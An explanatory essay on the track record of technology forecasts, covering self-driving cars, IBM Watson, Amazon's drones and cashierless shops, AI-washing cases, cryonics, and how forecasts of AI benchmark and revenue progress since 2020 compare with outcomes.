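The promise of self-driving cars came true late and in a narrower form. In 2016 "self-driving car" usually meant a car that you could own and that would take you anywhere, but in 2026 it mostly means a taxi that a company owns, runs within a mapped area and supports with remote staff. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes this support in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). When a Waymo's software can't decide what to do, a remote worker advises it. Companies don't publish how often this happens, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

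### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who has worked in AI for fifty years, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most of his predictions about cars say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | 2024 | Held. There are no such lanes. |
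| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Held. Waymo passed ten in 2026. |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Almost certain to hold. The share was about 8% in 2025. |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open. Waymo is in about 15 metro areas. |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo had something very close by 2024. |

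Brooks thinks his predictions have held up "pretty well" and were on the whole a little too optimistic. His assessment calls for some caution, because a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If electric cars reach 30% of sales in 2060, his forecast will still count as correct, although Brooks calls it far too optimistic.

On the prediction in the last row, Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He does not count the prediction as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars and the pick-up points are less flexible than a human driver's. The remote staff do matter for the economics, since driverless taxis were meant to save the cost of a driver. But a passenger in San Francisco gets more or less the service he described, eight years early, so it seems fairer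 to call the prediction a miss.

Brooks has also been too pessimistic more recently. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. By September, Tesla's Cybercab, which has neither steering wheel nor pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin. The service may not last, as trend's *Tesla* reports a dispute with the federal safety regulator over a rule that cars must have a brake pedal.

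The executives did far worse. Brooks keeps a table of twenty predictions about self-driving that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks chose which predictions to include and is strict about definitions, but the record would still be poor if he had misjudged a few of them. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude in 2017 that self-driving cars would never arrive. Adding ten years to every company's date would have given quite accurate predictions.

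### Watson in medicine

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon began selling the technology to hospitals. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would support its "Moon Shots" programme to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. The system was supposed to read patients' records alongside the medical literature and recommend treatments.

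University of Texas auditors reported three years later that the project had cost more than $62 million, of which $39.2 million went to IBM. MD Anderson's first contract with IBM was for $2.4 million, but the hospital repeatedly extended it. Doctors never used the system to treat patients outside pilot tests. Ordinary bad management was partly to blame. For example, the hospital switched to new electronic records partway through, and nobody connected Watson to them. The auditors said they were not judging the science.

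The science was also a problem. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which is usually written down somewhere. A cancer patient's file is full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, and in hard cases specialists disagree about the right treatment, so there is no agreed answer to learn from. IBM's related product, Watson for Oncology, learned largely from patients invented by doctors at a New York hospital, so it tended to reproduce that hospital's preferences. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details from internal IBM documents that described some of the product's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". There was no evidence that these had harmed anyone.

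IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies to support Watson. In 2022, after it had discontinued Watson's cancer-treatment adviser, IBM sold most of the Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a reported price of just over $1 billion. The buyer renamed it Merative and kept the data and software products.

Watson is not typical of medical AI, though. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. These devices do one narrow job on one kind of input, which is much less than IBM had promised.

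### Amazon's drones and shops

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told *60 Minutes* in December 2013 that drones might be delivering parcels to customers in four or five years. In 2019 another executive said it would happen "within months". Amazon began regular drone deliveries to American homes at the end of 2022, in two small places in California and Texas. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Amazon had already spent more than $2 billion on the project.

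A drone could carry a small parcel across a field in 2013, but coping with obstacles and weather was harder. In December 2024 two of Amazon's drones crashed at a test site in light rain because faulty sensor readings indicated that they had landed, and the software cut power to the propellers. In October 2025 two more hit the same crane in Arizona. Amazon was by then flying from a handful of American sites, and its target of 500 million parcels a year by the end of the decade looked remote. The start-up Zipline did better by picking an easier job. It began in 2016 by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda along fixed routes, and had made a million deliveries by 2024.

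Amazon announced its cashierless shops in December 2016 and opened the first to the public in Seattle in January 2018, a year later than planned. Cameras and shelf sensors tracked what shoppers picked up, and Amazon charged them when they left. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the company was considering as many as 3,000 shops by 2021, but it never opened more than a few dozen. In 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that staff in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal goal of 50 per 1,000. Amazon disputed this and said the staff mostly labelled data to improve the system. It removed the technology from its larger grocery shops in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that it would close its remaining Amazon Go shops.

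Amazon still licenses the system to stadiums, airports and hospitals, where customers are in a hurry and the range of goods is small. The technology more or less worked, but in an ordinary grocery shop it seems to have cost more than it was worth.

### Companies that invented their AI

In all these cases, engineers were trying to build the promised product. Some companies didn't try, and instead exaggerated or made up their use of AI, which regulators call "AI washing."

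The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, brought its first cases against companies for false claims about AI in March 2024. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI they didn't have. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with the great majority of them. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases manually.

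Builder.ai, a London company that said its AI made building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, raised around $450 million from investors including Microsoft. It collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. According to press reports, it had told lenders to expect 2024 sales of $220 million when the real figure was about $55 million. There is less evidence for the rumor that its AI was really 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a chatbot. Former employees denied this and said the company had built some genuine AI tools and openly employed engineers to write customers' apps.

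These cases concern false statements about the present, but it is very hard to punish a company for a forecast that fails. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's self-driving claims, partly because vague corporate optimism legally counts as "puffery", which investors aren't expected to rely on.

### Why the same thing keeps happening

A product has to handle rare situations as well as the typical ones that are enough for a demonstration. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes in 270 million miles, or roughly one every 263,000 miles. A self-driving system ten times as dangerous would have one every 26,300 miles, but it would still complete a 2,700-mile trip across America without hurting anyone about 90% of the time. Even a system a hundred times as dangerous would do so more than a third of the time. These numbers are rough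 because long trips are mostly on freeways, which are safer per mile than city streets. The coast-to-coast drive that Musk promised would have been impressive, but it would have been little evidence that the car was safe enough to sleep in.

Many rare cases can also occur at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day. The cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. This procedure had worked well in small power cuts, but this time Waymo didn't have enough people to answer the requests, and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

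Meanwhile, companies benefit from an announcement immediately. If Ford had said in 2016 that its driverless car would take until 2035, engineers and investors would have gone to a rival that said 2020. Customers also pay early. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid cash for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Kothari reports that Musk's $1 trillion pay package depends partly on having a million robotaxis in operation. All this can happen without anyone lying, because an executive who sincerely believes in an early date will raise more money than one who doesn't, so sincere optimists end up running the companies we hear from.

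The best evidence that announcements raise share prices regardless of substance comes from the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that took internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the name change. Companies that did little or no business on the internet gained about as much as the others.

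The evidence on AI is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies in 2019 and found no sign that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. It also found that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies. Outsiders had applied the label in many cases, so the 40% doesn't measure dishonesty, but the companies had little reason to correct the mistake.

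### Today's AI companies

The same incentives apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their leaders' forecasts about general AI help them raise money and recruit staff now, and nobody can check those forecasts for years. The gap between demonstration and product matters most for AI agents meant to work unattended, because nobody is there to catch a rare mistake, just as nobody is at the wheel of a Waymo.

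A programmer using an AI coding assistant can usually see within minutes whether its code works, and can cancel the subscription at the end of the month if it doesn't. Nobody in 2017 could test Ford's driverless car that way. A chatbot or coding assistant can also be wrong one time in ten and still be well worth paying for if checking its work is quicker than doing it, whereas a taxi that crashed on one trip in ten would be useless. These differences probably explain much of why language models became popular products so much faster than self-driving cars did.

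MD Anderson paid IBM $39.2 million for a system that its doctors never put into regular use, so payment alone is weak evidence that a product works. It is better evidence when the people using the product can judge the results and keep paying. Even then, it mainly shows what AI can do now with a person checking it. It is much weaker evidence that the checking will soon be unnecessary, which the boldest forecasts require. The AI companies' best evidence on that question comes from using their own models for research, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to release.

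## What did cryonics promise, and is it a fair comparison?

Cryonics is preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Sceptics about AI sometimes mention it alongside driverless cars as another unfulfilled promise. Its promise is harder to judge than those of Ford or IBM because its leading advocates set no date for revival. They did make some shorter-term predictions, most of which failed.

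### What the advocates said

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, started the cryonics movement with *The Prospect of Immortality*, which first appeared in 1962. *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* quotes its opening claim that "Most of us now living have a chance for personal, physical immortality". Ettinger based this on the fact that a body kept cold enough stays almost unchanged, and on the assumption that medicine, if civilisation lasts, should eventually be able to repair almost any damage, including the damage from freezing. On the dust jacket of the 1965 British edition, the publisher suggested that surgeons might need "fifty, or a hundred, or a thousand years" to learn to make such repairs.

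Later advocates tried to explain how the repairs would work. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines out of individual molecules, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that revival would have to wait for repair machines small enough to work inside cells. He described the order in which revivals would happen but gave no timetable. Doctors would start with the patients preserved by the best methods, and before trying to revive a patient from the 1980s, they would revive animals preserved by the methods of that decade.

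The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, writing in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994), called the exact date of repair "noncritical", since a frozen patient can wait and any time in the next few centuries would do. He also calculated the size of a complete record of the brain's atoms, which the repairs might need. At 100 bits for each atom in the brain, and ten atoms to store each bit, the record would fit in a little over a cubic metre. Physics therefore seems to allow such a record, but it is much harder to know whether anyone could ever make one, or whether a frozen brain still holds the information that matters.

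Two of Ettinger's nearer-term predictions are easier to check, and neither came true. He guessed that "most of us will be frozen by nondamaging methods" and assumed that entrepreneurs and governments would rush to develop cryonics, according to the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group.

Drexler told a cryonics gathering in 1985 that in about 20 years, plus or minus ten, computer-aided design, robotics and automated engineering would start to compress decades of technical progress into far less time. The talk, *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, cites Japan's ill-fated Fifth Generation project as part of the evidence. The compression hadn't obviously begun by 2015, the end of his range. Drexler also passed on biochemists' estimate that they would be designing proteins from scratch within 10 or 15 years, which turned out roughly right.

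### The first patients

In April 1966 a company in Phoenix froze a woman whose embalmed body had been in a mortuary refrigerator for two months. Her relatives had her thawed and buried within a year.

The first person frozen promptly after death was James Bedford, a 73-year-old retired psychology professor who died of cancer near Los Angeles on 12 January 1967. *The First Suspension* (Perry, 1991) describes a rather chaotic event. Bedford's doctor kept the blood moving with heart massage while ice cooled the body. Others injected a chemical that protects cells from freezing, then packed the body in dry ice. It then spent some time in a station wagon in the garage of one of the helpers, Robert Prehoda, until Prehoda's wife found out. Prehoda had written a few months earlier that freezing damages most brain cells beyond any conceivable repair.

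Bedford's son moved the body between storage sites for about two decades before handing it over to Alcor, a cryonics organisation now based in Arizona. An inspection in 1991 found no obvious deterioration, Inside Science reports, and the body is still at Alcor.

The other early patients fared much worse. Robert Nelson, a former television repairman who had helped freeze Bedford, kept later patients in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. The storage capsules had poor insulation and needed frequent refills of liquid nitrogen, and relatives who had agreed to pay for the refills often stopped paying. Perry (1992) reconstructs what followed. Nelson seems to have quietly let four people thaw by the end of 1971. A capsule holding three more, one of them an eight-year-old girl, ran out of liquid nitrogen by about mid-1974. In all, nine people thawed at Chatsworth. A court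 later ordered Nelson and a mortician to pay the families nearly $1 million, though Nelson never paid his share.

Of the 17 documented freezings through 1973, only Bedford's lasted. Failures have since become rare. Perry's main lesson from the early failures is that long-term storage should not depend on relatives who don't want to be frozen themselves.

The Cryonics Institute, which Ettinger founded in 1976, now charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Ettinger became its 106th patient in 2011. In the early 2020s, Alcor charged at least $200,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head. About half a dozen companies now offer some form of preservation, but together they have only hundreds of patients.

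### From ice to glass and back

The brain starts to deteriorate soon after the heart stops, so the preservation team has to work fast. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (2026) describes the preservation of Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who died in Arizona in December 2014. The team restarted Coles's circulation with a mechanical chest compressor, injected drugs to prevent clotting, cooled the body in ice water and replaced the blood with a solution used for preserving organs. Surgeons at Alcor then removed the head and pumped it full of cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze, before a pathologist took out the brain. Coles died at about ten in the morning, and by dinnertime the brain was in a container set to −140°C.

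The antifreeze is needed because ice damages tissue in several ways. Water outside the cells usually freezes first, leaving its salts in the remaining liquid. That liquid becomes so concentrated that it draws water out of the cells, which shrivel. Growing ice crystals also tear the tissue around them. Sperm and early embryos can survive freezing, but an organ also needs its blood vessels and the connections between its cells to survive.

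Vitrification avoids ice by turning the tissue to glass. Cryoprotectants replace much of the water, and the mixture thickens as it cools until it is solid but has no crystals. But cryoprotectants strong enough to prevent ice are also somewhat poisonous. They enter the brain slowly and draw water out of it, so the brain shrinks.

Glass is also brittle. The outside of a large organ cools and contracts before the middle, and the strain can crack it. Perry blames this for the cracks in the body of a six-year-old boy whom Nelson's group had cooled too quickly with liquid nitrogen in 1974. Storage at −140°C instead of liquid nitrogen's −196°C reduces the strain.

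Rewarming may be the hardest step. During warming, the glass softens while still well below freezing, and ice can then form. Fast warming leaves less time for ice to form, but uneven warming causes more cracks. Heat applied from outside takes longer to reach the middle of a bigger organ, so a method that works for an embryo can fail for a kidney.

Two kidney experiments show how far organ cryopreservation has got. In 2009 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and colleagues reported vitrifying a rabbit's kidney, rewarming it and transplanting it back. It kept the rabbit alive as its only kidney for 48 days, until the researchers killed the animal to examine the organ. This was a single success, and the kidney was damaged. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota did much better with rats. They filled the kidneys' blood vessels with iron oxide nanoparticles and stored the vitrified organs for up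 to 100 days. A rapidly alternating magnetic field then heated the particles, so the kidneys warmed evenly from within. Five rats with no other working kidney each received one, and within about a month the organs were working normally.

A rat's kidney weighs around a gram and a human brain about 1,400 grams. As of December 2026, nobody has revived a person or any other whole mammal from storage at these temperatures.

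### Would the memories still be there?

Many researchers no longer try to keep the brain alive, only to preserve its structure. Fahy and Robert McIntyre developed a method that first pumps in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that fixes the tissue in place by bonding neighbouring proteins together. Cryoprotectant can then go in slowly, without the usual shrinkage, and the brain can be cooled for storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the method a prize in 2016 for a rabbit's brain and another in 2018 for a pig's, after judges checked electron microscope images and found the connections between the neurons intact. But fixation kills every cell, so anyone preserved this way would need either molecular repair of the kind Drexler imagined or a computer emulation built from a scan of the brain.

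There is decent evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) points to operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their memories and personalities largely unchanged. In a separate experiment, worms remembered something they had learned before vitrification. One of the researchers who ran it concedes in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) that nobody has independently replicated the result and that a worm has about 300 neurons, while a person has 86 billion.

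Fahy reported in February 2026 that many of the cells in samples from Coles's brain regained much of their former shape when rewarmed and rehydrated, according to Sözcü's *Beyni 12 yıl boyunca -146°C'de dondurulmuş halde kaldı*. The Turkish newspaper also reports that electrical activity returned in mouse brain tissue after thawing. The mouse result is more impressive because it shows that some function can come back. Still, this was tissue in a dish, and nobody has shown that a mammal's memories survive.

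The historian Jill Lepore reported in *The Iceman* that laboratory scientists generally don't expect the dead to awaken, and that the consensus was that a thawed corpse turns to "mush". In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists a narrower question: if the glutaraldehyde method had been carried out perfectly on a brain, what is the chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it? The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so fairly few respondents held a view near the median.

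The survey's median date for the first emulation of a human brain was 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075. Specialists in the physical basis of memory gave a median probability of 30% for decoding memories, compared with 50% among the other neuroscientists, but the difference could easily be chance. Fewer than one in eight invitees took part. Emil Kendziorra, one of the survey's three authors, also runs the cryonics company Tomorrow.bio, but the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the bias.

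Physicians are more doubtful. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 334 American doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that ideal preservation would keep enough information for revival, and 47% called revival somewhat or very implausible. Tomorrow.bio's home page cites this survey as showing "a relevant chance" that revival will work. That goes well beyond the result, because the 25.5% covers only whether the information would survive, and someone would still have to invent a way to revive a person from it.

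### What is the chance worth?

Revival requires several things to go right, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones succeed. The numbers below are invented, but the surveys and the history give some guidance. The 61% for storage assumes a 0.5% risk of failure each year for a century, and the 37% assumes a 1% annual risk.

| What has to happen | Hopeful guess | Doubtful guess |
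|---|---|---|
| The preserved brain keeps enough information | 25% | 10% |
| The organisation keeps it cold for 100 years | 61% | 37% |
| Someone has by then invented a way to revive it | 30% | 5% |
| People are willing to do it and pay for it | 50% | 25% |
| All four | about 2.3% | about 0.05% |

Each figure assumes that the conditions above it have been met. A society stable enough to keep bodies cold for a century is probably also more likely to develop the technology, so ignoring this connection would make the overall probability too low. A sceptic could also lower it just by splitting the conditions into many small steps and giving each one a middling probability.

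At a price of $35,000, cryonics costs about $1.5 million per expected revival under the hopeful guess and about $76 million under the doubtful one. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. By that standard, cryonics is worth buying if the chance of revival is above about 0.27%, or one in 370. The hopeful guess is above that threshold and the doubtful one is below it. The standard is only a rough guide here, since nobody knows how long a revived person would live or whether they would enjoy it. No existing evidence can settle which guess is closer, so a reasonable person could sign up or decline.

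### How far the comparison with AI holds

The absence of revivals is very weak evidence against cryonics. Someone who predicted in 1967 that doctors would revive Bedford in about 2150 wouldn't have expected a revival by now. The idea hasn't failed, but it hasn't gained much credibility, and customers will be legally dead before anyone can find out whether their preservation worked. Almost the only ongoing measure of progress is the size and complexity of what survives rewarming. Fourteen years passed between the report on the rabbit's kidney and the one on the rats' kidneys.

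AI forecasts get far more feedback than the claims of cryonics do. Researchers test new models within days of release, METR updates its time horizons several times a year, and paying customers soon notice if a product is useless. The boldest forecasts also have dates, and the AI Futures Project's can be checked in 2027, while the central claim of cryonics has never been tested that way.

But some claims about AI resemble Ettinger's. "Superintelligence will eventually cure ageing" has no deadline, so a year of disappointing progress would be only weak evidence against it. A company that kept postponing its date for AGI while insisting that AGI was certain to arrive would make its forecast untestable.

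Drexler's 1985 forecast is the better warning from cryonics. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to think about a million times faster than human engineers, and relied on them to make progress "amazingly swift" by the time cell repair machines arrived. This is quite close to what people now call an intelligence explosion. Drexler's date for the start of the speed-up has passed, so the forecast belongs with the early misses of Simon and Good. The discussion of base rates covers how much such misses should count today.

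Advocates of both ideas also argue from a small chance of a huge benefit. Ettinger's British publisher pointed out that a frozen body has a better chance of revival than "one rotting in the ground", which would be true even if the chance were one in a billion. People similarly argue that even a 5% chance of transformative AI within a few years deserves a great deal of attention. They may well be right, but the size of the benefit only affects what is worth doing about a possibility and is not evidence that revival is likely or AGI is near.

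### The same people believe both

Drexler is one of several links between the two movements. Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, and Ray Kurzweil has signed up with Alcor. In 2018 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains well enough to upload them. Formosa Deportiva quotes him saying "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

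Some people are drawn to radical technology in general and would probably support both cryonics and the idea that AGI is imminent, whether AGI was two years away or fifty. If so, their support is about equally likely in either case and can't help anyone tell which is true. A sceptic might conclude from the overlap that AI forecasts come from people who will believe anything, and an enthusiast that far-sighted people tend to be right about several things at once, but both would be reading too much into it.

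Not all of these people reached the two beliefs independently, either. In the 1985 talk, Drexler advised cryonicists to take an "indirect approach" and get technical audiences interested in molecular machines first, because interest in cryonics would tend to follow. He said this had worked with a study group at MIT. When people pick up several ideas from the same speakers, their agreement on those ideas adds little evidence beyond the original argument.

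A person's record on other technologies matters when they ask others to trust their judgement alone, but cryonics adds little to anyone's record because its main claim is still unresolved. The shared membership matters even less for evidence that others can check. For example, whether an AI model completes a programming task doesn't depend on whether its developers plan to have their brains preserved.

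If AI does come to outperform the best scientists, someone may well find a way to repair a vitrified brain before 2125, so progress in AI should make cryonics look somewhat more promising. But whether the brains at Alcor can be repaired has almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

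## Have forecasts of AI since 2020 been too bold or too cautious?

Since 2020, most forecasts of how well AI would do on difficult tests have been too cautious, including many by AI researchers. The boldest forecasts of AGI, such as Elon Musk's, predicted it too early. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and jobs by now, and they were right. People on both sides can therefore claim a good record by choosing which forecasts to cite.

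### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared events over the 18 months to October 2026 with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads, the public and he himself had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company heads were mostly a little too optimistic.

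Many of these forecasts come from a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The table combines Todd's figures with some comparisons the institute published in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

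| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, public 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
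| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. The miss for 2025 was small, since the score was about 40% and the typical expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41%, so the result was well within the range they thought plausible. The later result was a much bigger surprise, because the typical expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years early.

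Some of this jump came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). The experts were forecasting scores on the old version, while the 94% is almost certainly from the new one. If every error had made the official answer wrong, even a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58% on the old version, though the real maximum was probably higher. But the corrections can't explain why AI now solves nearly all of the corrected problems.

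LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, is a noisier measure. According to a note below the institute's post, the set used had only 15 problems, and the leading models had each solved one when the survey went out. GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%, the score the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. A few lucky answers can change such a score substantially, so the five-year error is less significant than it sounds.

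The experts' forecast for time horizons was too low, even though they had unusually recent information. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, and expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and in October still thought that was on track.

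The revenue result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of testing, since customers had to decide that the product was worth paying for. Revenue is also the one measure on which Todd's forecast may prove too bold. He expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how scores grow on a new test. When a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so an AI that does terribly on a test can be only a few doublings from a respectable score. Some experts on the panel wrongly assumed that the fastest progress was already over. One mathematician doubted that language models would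 ever "excel at complex math".

### Earlier forecasts

Older forecasts erred in the same direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, usually called "Bio Anchors", that forecast when AGI would become affordable. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the computation available to AI companies was growing. She then calculated when companies would have enough. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

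Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra was right about most of the things her critics attacked, including the claim that progress would come from more computation, but that her date for AGI was about twenty years too late. The judgment about the date rests on a comparison with newer forecasts, because AGI has not arrived. If it arrives in 2053, her forecast will look excellent.

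The 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those were about AI tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
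|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses count for less than four independent ones would, because language models improved at all these things together. The participants were also far too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had expected.

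Forecasts of the Olympiad result became much more accurate as it approached. By March 2025, the median forecast among 15 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a publicly available model would achieve gold in November 2025 (*When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*). Forecasters on the site have also overestimated progress. For one date in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast was 76.3% and the result was 69.6%.

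Forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answering in 2025, were closer but gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by the end of 2027, and Todd gave 7%.

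### Did the enthusiasts do better?

People who expected very fast progress came closest on the whole, as we would expect if almost everyone was too cautious. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve in 2025. Most had found it through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to represent opinion more broadly.

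| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

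The enthusiasts overestimated progress on only one of the five tests, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, while the institute's experts, who answered about half a year later, were nine percentage points too low. People who already believed in fast progress forecast the test results about right, so Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI needs a qualification.

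Cotra came third in that survey, but she too made a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by December, which was already above the long-run trend of somewhat under 20 hours. Within weeks, a model that solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time convinced her that 24 hours was much too low, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. It may never be possible to score either forecast properly, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

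Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best-known record among the enthusiasts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026, which according to Williams has held up surprisingly well. It deserves credit, but also some caution, because a story is harder to score than a percentage. Readers have to decide which details matter. People also chose it as an example after seeing how events turned out. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, a few would look good now by luck, and we would remember those. Kokotajlo reduced this problem by making another public forecast, "AI 2027", which anyone could follow from the start.

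Events have moved somewhat more slowly than in that scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated in August that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which they had helped to write. By that estimate, the 16 months after its publication in April 2025 brought about 11 to 14 months of the progress it described. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario projected. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

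The forecasters made this assessment themselves, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* rates their accuracy lower. It compares the scenario with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Both assessments could be right, since the 70–90% is an overall figure and Naam is looking at messy work inside companies. But the scenario depends on AI doing that kind of work next, so his objection matters more than the revenue figure.

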